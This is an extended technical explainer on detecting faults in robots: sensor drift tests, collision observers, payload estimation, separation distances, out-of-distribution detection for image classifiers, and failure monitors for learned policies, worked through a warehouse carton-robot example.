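gₖ = max(0, gₖ₋₁ + zₖ − 0.5), with an alarm when gₖ > 5

Here zₖ is the latest residual divided by its standard deviation. Subtracting 0.5 each time makes the sum fall back towards zero while the sensor is sound. After a drift of one standard deviation, zₖ averages 1, so the sum grows by about 0.5 per pick and reaches the limit of 5 after about ten picks. A test that reacted only to single readings more than three standard deviations too high would take over 40 picks on average to detect the same drift. A second sum with the sign of zₖ reversed detects drift in the other direction. Engineers can change the 0.5 and the limit to trade detection speed against false alarms.

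### When two sensors fail together

A second sensor can also supply the prediction. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a monitor that checks whether each object detected by one camera of a stereo pair also appears in the other camera's view. If the object is missing there, the second camera's detector may have overlooked it. Another monitor in the survey uses lidar to find the edges of a road, then compares them with the area that a camera-based program has labelled as road.

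Such cross-checks detect only disagreement, so they fail when both sensors are wrong in the same way. If dust covers both of the carton robot's shelf cameras and both miss the same carton, their outputs match and the check detects no fault. This is a *common-cause failure*, which can also result from a shared power supply, a knock to the bracket that holds both cameras, or a fault in the software that processes both images.

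Failures with a common cause greatly weaken the protection of a second sensor. Suppose a robot has two cameras, and each fails in one shift out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both cameras fail in the same shift once in a million shifts. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 10,000 shifts, a hundred times as often. Adding a third identical camera on the same bracket would hardly help.

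Combining sensors works better when they have different weaknesses. In the wheelchair tests, the film over the lidar's opening did not affect the tilt sensor, and the vibration that disconnected the tilt sensor did not interrupt the lidar. But both sensors depended on the same power supply and main computer. Chandra and colleagues warn that one sensor failing while the other keeps working does not prove that the two are independent.

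### Weighing the load in motion

The usual way to check the payload is to weigh it with the force sensor in the wrist. *Wrench-Aware Admittance Control for Unknown-Payload Manipulation* (2026) gives the relation

f = m(a − g)

where f is the measured force, m the mass of the load, a the acceleration of its centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity, which points down. The acceleration of the load matters. If the arm lifts a 4 kg carton with an upward acceleration of 1 m/s², the sensor measures 43 N. A program that ignored the acceleration would calculate a mass of 4.4 kg and reject a perfectly good carton.

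The sensor also measures how strongly the load twists the wrist, which lets the robot estimate where the centre of mass is. If the two taped cartons are each 30 cm wide and the robot grips the middle of one, their common centre of mass lies 15 cm to the side, and their combined 4 kg exerts a torque of 5.9 N·m on the wrist. A single, evenly packed carton gripped in the middle would exert almost none. The robot could therefore detect the taped pair even if the warehouse's records wrongly listed a single 4 kg carton.

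### The momentum observer

Many robot arms have no wrist sensor, and a wrist sensor cannot measure a person pushing against the robot's elbow. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) compares methods that use only the sensors in the joints. The most direct method calculates the torque the motors should need for the current movement and compares it with the torque they produce. But this requires the acceleration of each joint, which software usually has to calculate from changes in position, and that calculation greatly amplifies the noise in the position measurements.

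The *generalised-momentum observer* avoids the problem by keeping an account of the arm's momentum:

p = M(q) q̇

r(t) = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ + Cᵀ(q, q̇) q̇ − g(q) + r) ds ]

- q and q̇ are the angles and speeds of the joints.
- M(q) is the inertia matrix, which describes how hard the arm is to accelerate in its current pose. Multiplying it by the joint speeds gives the generalised momentum p.
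- τ is the torque from the motors, which the software can calculate from their electric current.
- Cᵀ(q, q̇) q̇ accounts for effects of the arm's own motion, such as centrifugal forces, and g(q) is the torque due to gravity.
- K is the gain, which sets how fast the observer responds.
- r is the residual, with one value in newton-metres for each joint.

The integral adds up the momentum the arm should have gained. Any momentum left over must come from something outside the model, such as a person's hand. If the model is exact, r follows the external torque with a short delay, reaching 63% of a sudden change after 1/K seconds. Haddadin and colleagues found gains (K) of 25 to 75 per second practical on their arm, which gives delays of about 13 to 40 ms.

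One suggested way to set the alarm limit is to run the robot through its normal movements without contact, record the largest residual at each joint and add a safety margin. A higher gain makes the observer respond faster but lets through more noise. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) warns that a badly chosen gain can cause false contact detections, and combines joint sensors with inertial sensors to ease the trade-off between speed and noise.

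In one experiment, Haddadin and colleagues drove a lightweight arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 m/s. The observer detected the collision about 5 ms after contact began. This was faster than the delays above suggest because the residual only had to pass the alarm limit, not reach its full value. But the contact lasted only about 10 ms, so half of it was over before the robot could react. In another experiment, a person blocked the moving arm with a hand, and the arm came to rest in about 200 ms. The observer cannot prevent the first blow, but it can keep the arm from pushing against or trapping someone afterward.

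### Heavy carton, collision or friction?

Suppose the warehouse's records list a carton at 4 kg, but it weighs 7 kg. The robot holds it 0.8 m out from the shoulder joint. The extra 3 kg produce a torque of

3 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m = 23.5 N·m

The observer's model does not include this torque, so it appears in the shoulder's residual. A collision or unexpected friction could produce a residual of the same size, but each behaves differently:

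| Cause | Change over time | Change with the arm's position or movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier carton | Appears at the lift and lasts until release | Grows with reach: 11.8 N·m at 0.4 m, 23.5 N·m at 0.8 m |
| Collision | Jumps within milliseconds | Affects no joint beyond the point of contact |
| Friction | Changes slowly with temperature and wear | Reverses when the joint reverses |

The robot can separate friction from weight by slowly raising and lowering the carton. If the residual is 27.5 N·m on the way up and 19.5 N·m on the way down, the average, 23.5 N·m, comes from the weight, and half the difference, 4 N·m, comes from friction.

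Which joints have nonzero residuals also helps distinguish a push from a heavy payload. A push on the elbow leaves the wrist residuals at zero, because the wrist is further along the arm. A heavy carton in the gripper can affect the residuals at every joint between the base and the gripper.

Haddadin and colleagues suggest using a high-pass filter to detect sudden impacts when the robot's payload model is wrong. The filter removes slow changes from the residual and keeps fast ones, so the constant torque from the heavy carton soon disappears from the collision signal. It also weakens the signal from an arm that slowly presses someone against a shelf, so the robot still has to check the unfiltered residual.

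Raising the alarm limit would be the wrong way to deal with the heavy carton. Suppose the limit at the shoulder is 10 N·m, and an engineer raises it to 30 N·m to stop overweight cartons from setting off the collision alarm. Later the arm comes down on a person while holding one of these cartons. The person's body pushes up, against the carton's weight, so the contact must first cancel the 23.5 N·m from the carton's extra weight and then add another 30 N·m to trigger the alarm. At a reach of 0.8 m, this takes 67 N. With the correct weight in the model and the old limit, 12.5 N would have been enough.

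The better remedy is to correct the weight in the model. Shan and Pham (2024), in *Fast Payload Calibration for Sensorless Contact Estimation Using Model Pre-training*, do this for an industrial arm without force sensors. A short movement covers few of the arm's possible poses, so the estimated payload may fit the data from those poses and still give wrong torques elsewhere. Shan and Pham therefore trained neural networks in advance on data from 69 combinations of mass and centre of mass, collected over the arm's whole range of movement. The arm then needs only one four-second movement to identify a new payload.

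The four-second movement would add 67 minutes over 1,000 picks, so the carton robot should make it only when the measured and recorded weights disagree. The heaviest payload in the training data was 2.73 kg. A robot that handles cartons of up to 5 kg would need heavier examples, including some above its limit, because it most needs to recognise overweight cartons.

### How far away a person must be

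Physics also predicts how much room the robot needs to stop before it reaches someone. The *protective separation distance* is

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + C

where vₕ is the person's speed and vᵣ the robot's. Tᵣ is the time the robot takes to react, Tₛ the time it takes to brake and B the distance it covers while braking. C stands for the margins, which allow for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it. The formula comes from the international safety rules for industrial robots.

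Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the gripper moves towards them at 1 m/s. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, and the margins add up to 0.2 m. If it brakes evenly, its average speed while braking is 0.5 m/s, so B is 0.2 m. The distance is

S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 m

The person's travel accounts for 0.8 m of this, so the distance depends heavily on the person's assumed speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the relevant standard sets 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching hand. At 2 m/s, the carton robot would need 1.5 m.

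Some researchers assume much lower speeds. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 m/s for the person because the workspace is small, and 0.3 m/s for the robot, a UR5 arm. If the robot brakes at a constant rate, the paper's other values give a required separation of about 0.35 m, which would rise to about 0.63 m if someone reached in at 2 m/s. The list of operating assumptions should therefore include that people near the robot move slowly, which the robot can check with the same sensor that measures their distance.

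A fixed zone around the robot's whole working area causes many unnecessary stops. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) instead places a sphere around each link of the arm and recalculates its radius every 0.1 seconds, making it larger when the robot moves faster. Safety interventions increased production time by 11%. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 16 cm between calculations, so the reaction time has to include this interval.

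Robots can also slow down as a person approaches. In the work cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective zone and an outer warning zone. The robot slows steadily as someone crosses the warning zone and stops when they reach the edge of the protective zone.

### How an overweight carton shortens the safety margin

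The formula assumes that the robot can brake as fast as it did in testing. A heavier load has more momentum, so the same motors and brakes take longer to stop it. Suppose an overweight carton stretches the braking time from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. The distance travelled while braking rises to 0.3 m, and

S = 1.6 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.72 m

If the software still uses the old figure of 1.3 m, it will calculate that a person 1.5 m away has 20 cm to spare, when the gap is actually 22 cm too short. The distance sensor is working and the formula is correct, but the check fails because of a wrong assumption about weight elsewhere in the robot's list. This is another reason to weigh each carton before the arm swings out.

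The 2 m limit in the carton robot's table would cover this case, but not several problems at once. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which the required distance starts at 1.90 m. It rises to 2.86 m when the robot's braking weakens from 2.0 to 1.2 m/s², its reaction takes 60 ms longer and its sensor uncertainty grows by 10 cm. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase. A person at 2 m would seem safe by the original calculation but would be 86 cm too close.

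The carton robot stops thousands of times a shift in normal work, so it can measure its braking without special tests. It can compare each stopping time with the one its model predicts for that speed and load, and use the cumulative-sum test to detect worn brakes. Yang and colleagues caution against putting such measurements into the formula as exact values. It is safer to calculate the distance using the worst braking that the robot's engineers have tested and allowed for. The robot then uses the daily measurements to detect when its braking has become worse than that limit, not to let people come closer after a run of good stops.

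### What the model leaves out

A residual can reveal an error only if the error changes something that the robot measures and the model predicts. Haddadin and colleagues show that the momentum observer misses forces that produce no torque at any joint. If the arm is fully stretched and someone pushes its tip straight back towards the base, the joint torques may not change. Errors can also cancel out. If a 7 kg carton catches on the edge of the shelf during the trial lift, the shelf may carry 3 kg of it, and the wrist sensor will read the expected 4 kg.

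Models of the workspace leave out parts of its shape. The wheelchair's lidar scans a single horizontal plane, so it cannot detect a drop in the floor or an object hanging above that plane. The two taped cartons create a similar gap because the robot calculates its distance to people from the gripper, and the far edge of the second carton is 45 cm from the gripper. A person 1.3 m from the gripper may be only 85 cm from the cardboard.

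The model may also not represent the kind of object in the gripper. Suppose someone puts a 3 kg sack of rice on the shelf in place of a 3 kg carton. The weight is right, the centre of mass is under the gripper, the sensors are clean and the aisle is empty, so every residual stays near zero. The robot then starts to carry the sack using a program written for boxes.

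## Recognising objects and scenes the robot was not built for

The sack of rice passed every physical check because it weighed as much as a carton and hung the same way. A camera image is more likely to show the difference, and the carton robot has an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories. But suppose its makers trained it only on cartons, which it sorts into small, large and damaged. It will put the sack into one of those three categories, possibly with 98% confidence, and it will do the same with a leaking bottle or a cat.

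### Where the confidence comes from

The network computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each category. A formula called softmax then converts the logits into shares:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for category k, and the sum runs over all three categories. The shares add up to 1 whatever is in the picture, so no share is left for "none of these". If the logits for the picture of the cat are 1 for small, 6 for large and 2 for damaged, the share for large is 403.4/413.5, or about 98%.

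The network learned only the features that distinguish one kind of carton from another. If it recognises large cartons because they fill most of the picture and have no torn edges, it may mistake a big cat for one, since the cat can have both features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs, which may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that happens to share a feature separating cats from dogs.

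A robot needs *open-set recognition*, which means classifying known objects and rejecting everything else. It usually does this with an *out-of-distribution score*, a number that should be high for inputs unlike the training data. If the score exceeds a threshold, the robot leaves the object alone.

### Confidence and energy

The cheapest score is the classifier's own confidence, with a low top share counting as unfamiliar. It needs nothing beyond the existing outputs, but the cat passes at 98%. The *energy score* uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax throws away:

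E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A real large carton might produce logits of 7, 12 and 8. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the carton also gets 98%. But its energy is −12.0 and the cat's is −6.0, so a threshold of −9 would separate them.

Familiar and unfamiliar real images are seldom easy to separate. Li and colleagues tested energy and similar scores on 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

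These scores also produce false alarms. A photograph of several objects gives an uncertain output because several labels fit, even though such photographs are common in ImageNet. The carton robot might refuse a carton half hidden behind another for the same reason. The scores measure uncertainty about which known label is right, and that uncertainty can be low even for an object that fits none of the labels.

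### Distance in feature space

Before computing the logits, the network condenses the picture into a list of numbers called *features*. Engineers can record the features of familiar images and measure how far a new image lies from them. The *Mahalanobis distance* does this with the same formula as the innovation test, using features in place of position errors:

d²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

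Here e(x) is the feature list of image x, μ_c is the average feature list for category c, and Σ_c is the covariance matrix of that category's features. The score is the distance to the nearest category.

Suppose there are only two features and large cartons are the nearest category. They average 4 on the first feature and 2 on the second, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2 and no correlation. An image with features (6, 2) scores (2/1)² = 4, and an image with features (4, 3) scores (1/0.2)² = 25. The second image is closer to the average in straight-line distance but much more unusual, because large cartons hardly vary in the second feature.

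A simpler version stores the features of many normal images and measures the distance from a new image's features to the closest stored match. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) applies this to a robot running a learned policy, with an alarm whenever the distance exceeds a threshold. Both versions need access to the features and a set of images that covers normal work.

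Feature-based detectors fail when the network's features don't distinguish unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network had not needed to separate dogs from cats during training. Similarly, a network trained to sort cartons by size and damage may have no feature for whether a surface is cardboard.

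Irrelevant features also cause trouble by adding noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful features, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and the best choice for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse.

### Reconstruction

Another family of methods trains a network to reconstruct normal images. The network should reconstruct an unfamiliar object badly, so a large difference between the image and its reconstruction triggers a warning.

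Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026), in *Identifying the Unknown*, built such a system for NICOL, a humanoid robot that works at a table. They took 7,500 pictures of the table without the objects the robot would have to find, varying the light and the position of the robot's arms. During training, they pasted pictures of objects onto the table and taught the network both to redraw the scene without them and to mark the pasted areas directly. When a real object appears, the system puts a box around the area that differs from the expected table, and a second network names the object inside.

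On test scenes with 28 physical objects, the system found objects of any kind with an average precision of 88.2%, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. On rarer objects, such as a karabiner and an audio amplifier, the best version found and correctly named 82.6%. YOLOE, a general-purpose detector with a fixed list of 4,585 labels, did so for 14.2%. Without an optional step that refines the boxes, the system takes about half a second per image, fast enough for a robot to inspect a shelf before reaching into it.

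This approach suits the carton robot because its shelves stay in the same place. The system could find a sack without any training pictures of sacks, and the robot could refuse any item that the second network did not name as a carton. However, the range of normal backgrounds must be known, so the system might mistake a new poster behind the shelf for an object. Redrawing also worked poorly for grey and white objects, so Allgeuer and colleagues needed the direct marking too.

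The reconstructed copy can consist of image features instead of pixels, as in *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (Ribeiro, Antypas and colleagues, 2026). Adding the robot's internal sensor readings and a description of how objects in the scene relate to each other improved detection further.

### Density, and the house-number problem

A *density model* estimates how probable an image is under the training data. This seems the most direct way to detect unfamiliar images, since they should have a low probability.

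Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several types of density model on small photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses. But the models rated photographs of house numbers as more likely than the kind of photographs they had learned from. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that much of this effect arises because plain images get the highest likelihoods, whatever they show. For the carton robot, a smooth white plastic tub could score as more normal than a carton covered in print.

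That paper also proposes correcting the score for the complexity of the image. With this correction, density models matched or beat the best detectors of the time. Even so, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, warns that some density models capture correlations between pixels rather than the meaning of the scene.

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density model is the wrong tool for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In their example, each input is a single number instead of an image. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one of the same width centred on 2. A correct density model gives −2 and 2 the same suspicion score, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives larger values higher suspicion scores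 and reaches 0.92. To choose the better score, the detector's builder would have to know which side the unfamiliar values lie on, and the familiar data do not contain that information.

### Disagreement between networks

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Disagreement between the networks is a better sign that a picture is unfamiliar than their average uncertainty. Suppose two networks both give a picture a 50% chance of showing a large carton. The picture is probably ambiguous, perhaps because the carton is medium-sized. If one network gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement means that the training data did not determine the answer.

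An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the training and computing of one. The survey by Rahman and colleagues cites a comparison in which ensembles performed strongly on safety-related measures. But networks with similar training can all be wrong in the same way. Li and colleagues also found that more data can make this family of methods worse at detecting unfamiliar images. They tested a related method, which estimates how uncertain a network's parameters are, on a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added familiar images, the uncertainty shrank and the method detected unfamiliar images less well.

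### Adding a category for everything else

Engineers can also add a fourth category, "something else", to the classifier and train it on pictures of bottles, sacks and cats. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the "something else" examples. It worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters, which are closer to porcupines. The extra category is useful for objects that engineers can predict will turn up in a warehouse, but it gives little assurance about objects they don't predict.

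A variant called *outlier exposure* keeps the original categories and trains the network to be uncertain about the extra pictures. In the same study, it improved detection on most benchmarks but lowered accuracy on familiar objects under altered conditions by more than 10%. A warehouse robot trained this way might get better at refusing bottles but worse at recognising cartons in dim light.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

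All these scores aim at novelty, but the robot's owner cares about mistakes. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should target the classifier's errors directly. They call an input *out of model scope* if the classifier gets it wrong, whether or not it resembles the training data. The carton robot's classifier can meet all four combinations:

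| | Classifier is right | Classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | Ordinary carton in good light | Sound carton labelled "damaged" because of a shadow |
| Unlike the training data | Carton in a new colour | Cat labelled "large carton" |

A perfect novelty detector would reject everything in the bottom row and accept everything in the top row. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector in 54 scenarios by using the known origin of each image. In the scenarios with entirely new kinds of objects, it typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors occurred on ordinary images. It missed more in scenarios with altered images.

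It would also discard correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of a set of test images, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

The existing scores remain useful under this definition, but engineers have to judge them by the errors they catch, which changes the ranking of methods. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to set thresholds, adopts the same definition. Guérin and colleagues also suggest fitting the monitor only on training images that the classifier gets right. For one simple monitor, this raised the share of errors detected from 75% to 77% with almost no increase in false alarms.

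Novelty still matters when deciding what to repair. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) starts from the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside this domain. A rare European sign lies inside it but may have too few training images. The model may also handle a sign badly despite plenty of training images, because the training settings were poor.

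The carton robot should refuse a sack, which is outside its domain. If it keeps refusing cartons with a seasonal print, its makers should collect pictures of them. If it mislabels a common carton, they need to change the training. A distance score may not flag this mistake, because pictures of that carton are already in the familiar set.

### What the mistake does to the task

The classifier correctly labels the carton with a wet base as a large carton, so it does not belong in the right-hand column of the table. Even a perfect monitor of the classifier's errors would not flag it, and the base would tear over the aisle.

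Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, therefore ask how an unfamiliar input affects the whole task. In their example, a delivery drone whose vision system misses an unfamiliar bird far away will probably be unaffected, but it may crash if the system misses a nearby tree. Similarly, the carton robot can delay dealing with an unidentified object two shelves away, but it must respond immediately if the object is in its gripper or the arm's path.

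This view allows the monitor to use everything the robot can measure, not just the classifier's input. Sinha and colleagues suggest comparing a learned grasp with one computed by classical methods, or using another sensor to judge whether the robot can handle the object. The trial lift from the carton robot's list is one such check. Sinha and colleagues also point out that a robot must always do something, so an alarm helps little unless the designers have prepared a safe response. For example, a household robot could avoid handling an object it does not recognise rather than risk dropping it.

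Mistakes with a common cause can also occur in one image after another. If a lamp over the aisle breaks, each new image is as dark as the last, and a detector may miss the same person in all of them. Most tests of out-of-distribution scores use separate, shuffled images, so they cannot reveal these runs of mistakes.

An experiment on a real crane shows that a monitor can miss faults if it checks only appearance. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, recorded 240 runs of a robotic crane, including 40 with a blow to the load or cable and 120 with a weakened motor. A weakened motor looks normal but changes how the load moves. The team's system, AWARE, uses cameras to estimate the crane's position and the operator's commands, then predicts how the load should move. It also estimates hidden properties such as motor strength.

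With cameras alone, AWARE did 26% better than the strongest alternative and identified the failing motor in 88% of cases where the fault was within the range covered in training. One alternative was the detector from AESOP, which also uses a language model to choose a fallback. That detector reached an average precision of 0.24, compared with 0.17 for a random signal. The researchers excluded runs with blocked cameras, so AWARE would still need the sensor checks described earlier.

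### Familiar objects in the wrong combination

Suppose a worker with a carton is standing at the shelf. The robot's training data contain many people and cartons, and the classifier labels both correctly, but the robot then reaches for the carton she is holding.

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues call such cases *semantic anomalies* in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023). They cite Tesla cars that reacted to unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck, or braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The cars arguably detected these objects correctly, but should have ignored them given the context.

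Feature distances tend to miss these cases because every part of the scene has a close match in the normal data. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) showed this in simulated driving scenes in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*. They divided each image into 256 patches and compared each patch with patches from normal drives. The method flagged 57% of the frames with a strange object, such as an elephant on the road, but only 4% of those with a stop sign on a billboard. Comparing whole objects and filtering out small detections raised the billboard figure to 17%. Storing more normal images would reduce false alarms, but it would also add more ordinary stop signs and billboards for the anomaly to match.

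Language models can use general knowledge about what belongs where to detect anomalies. Elhafsi and colleagues converted camera images from a simulated car into lists of objects and asked a language model, twice a second, whether anything might confuse the car. The model detected 92% of the anomalies, compared with 48% for a Mahalanobis score and 30% for SCOD, which measures uncertainty in the object detector. But it also raised an alarm on 22% of ordinary observations. When the researchers gave it perfect descriptions of the scenes, it detected every anomaly and the false alarms fell to 8%, so most of its mistakes came from the step that turned images into text.

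The 92% detection rate is probably too high. Elhafsi and colleagues counted an anomaly as detected if the model raised at least one alarm while the anomaly was in view. In the runs with anomalies, 12% of ordinary observations set off a false alarm. If alarms occurred independently at that rate, a monitor that ignored the anomaly would still have a 47% chance of "detecting" one that stayed in view for five observations. Ronecker and colleagues, who counted every frame separately, found that GPT-4o flagged only 12% of the billboard stop signs in similar scenes. The models and prompts also differed, so the counting rule explains only part of the gap.

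The language model could not replace the older scores, because it missed most of the object detector's mistakes. SCOD raised an alarm for 80% of these mistakes and the language model for 9%, with false-alarm rates of 46% and 42% respectively. A robot that faces both problems needs both kinds of monitor.

Elhafsi and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. Sometimes they added an object that looked like a block, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model, working from written descriptions, flagged 86% of these look-alikes and 16% of harmless extra objects. A reconstruction network flagged 51% of the look-alikes and 24% of the harmless objects. Neither method predicted failure well, partly because even with no extra object on the table, the arm failed in about 30% of attempts.

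Newer work checks the robot's action along with the scene. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, point out that an odd scene does not make a driver's behaviour wrong. For example, a car should drive past a painted stop sign rather than brake for it. Their monitor uses the early part of a video to predict what the car should do, then compares this prediction with what the car did.

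On 235 generated clips, the monitor detected 77.3% of the wrong actions and raised false alarms on 12% of the right ones. A single-step version, which judged the whole video at once, detected 53.6% and raised false alarms on 7.2%. In a variant of the test, the monitor detected 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually the more dangerous mistakes. The monitor took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip, so for now it is a tool for reviewing recordings.

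An explicit rule may be enough for known combinations. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines an anomaly as a violation of a rule about the scene rather than a statistical outlier, and uses a vision-language model to check the rules. For the carton robot, a rule could be that it may grip a carton only if the carton is resting on a shelf and no hand is touching it.

### What familiar examples cannot teach

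Better networks will improve these figures, but only within mathematical limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when detection is *learnable*. It is learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error when given enough of them. The same algorithm must do this for every case in a stated range.

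It has been proved that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs across every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar data. The main obstacle is that the same input could belong to either group. Even when the groups don't overlap, detection can be unlearnable, because any finite set of examples leaves gaps and the examples don't show what belongs in those gaps. If all the training cartons are brown or white, a blue box may be a new kind of carton or a plastic tub.

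For a basic type of neural network, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable in all non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible grey images of just 10 by 10 pixels. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. They also found cases where detection is learnable, including images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in content and style.

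Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the algorithm may use as many examples as each case requires. But detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance from familiar ones. The detector can then accept any input within that distance of an example it has seen and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as it sees more examples.

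A detector can still need an enormous number of examples. If normal cartons varied in one feature over a range ten times the known distance, a handful of examples would be enough, but if they varied that much in each of ten independent features, it would take billions. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data are easier to handle than the worst case.

Designers can create some of that separation themselves. The warehouse could put a printed code on every approved carton and have the robot refuse anything without a readable one. The robot would then reject a cat, a sack or a bottle without needing a model of any of them. The code would not help with the wet base, because a wet carton and a dry one can produce the same picture from the front. No score computed from that picture can separate them, however many images the engineers collect. The robot needs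 a measurement that the water changes, such as how far the base sags in the trial lift.

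## Noticing that a learned policy is failing

The carton robot's engineers could list its assumptions because they had written its program and knew what each part required. Many newer robots run on a *learned policy*, a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions directly into movements. Most of these policies come from *imitation learning*, in which people steer the robot through a task many times and the network learns to copy them. Such a policy's assumptions are implicit in its training data. If every demonstration was done in bright light with one carton in the gripper, the policy may depend on both conditions, and on others that nobody noticed.

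A policy can also fail in familiar surroundings. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists compounding errors among the causes of failure, along with the open-ended variety of real settings and their differences from the training data. If a reach ends 1 cm off, the gripper is in a position that few demonstrations include, so the next movement is likely to be slightly worse, and the one after that worse still.

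*Vision-language-action models*, or VLAs, are learned policies that also take a written instruction, so they can attempt tasks they were not trained on. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) put VLAs' success rates at 80–90% on familiar tasks but 30–60% on new ones.

A learned policy can fail in many ways, even on a simple task. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained a policy to put a square piece on a peg. In different runs it dropped the piece early or late, left it tilted in one of three ways, or never picked it up. An engineer could write a check for each of these failures, but only after seeing it happen, and the check would work only for this task.

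Monitors for learned policies therefore look for general signs that a run is going wrong. Nearly all compute a score at every step and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold, which their designers usually set from the scores of successful runs. They differ mainly in what they base the score on: the robot's observations, its planned movements, activity inside the policy's network, the predicted result of the next movement, or a second model's assessment of the video.

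### Unfamiliar observations

Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. It condenses the camera images into features and combines them with readings of the robot's own state, such as whether the gripper is open. A network then learns to turn these observations into noise that follows a bell curve. A familiar observation produces numbers mostly between −2 and 2, while an unfamiliar one tends to produce larger numbers. The score is the sum of the squares of these numbers. If there were only two numbers, (0.5, −1) would score 1.25 and (4, 3) would score 25.

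The researchers compared this score with eight others on four simulated tasks and two tasks on a real two-armed robot. The best score in each setting averaged a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy a robot's owner can expect, because the owner has to choose one score in advance.

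The robot tests also included conditions missing from the training data, such as a green towel where the policy had learned with white and grey ones. Most scores raised many more false alarms in these conditions when their thresholds had been set in ordinary ones, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone has to know about the change and collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues add that some flagged successes were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures.

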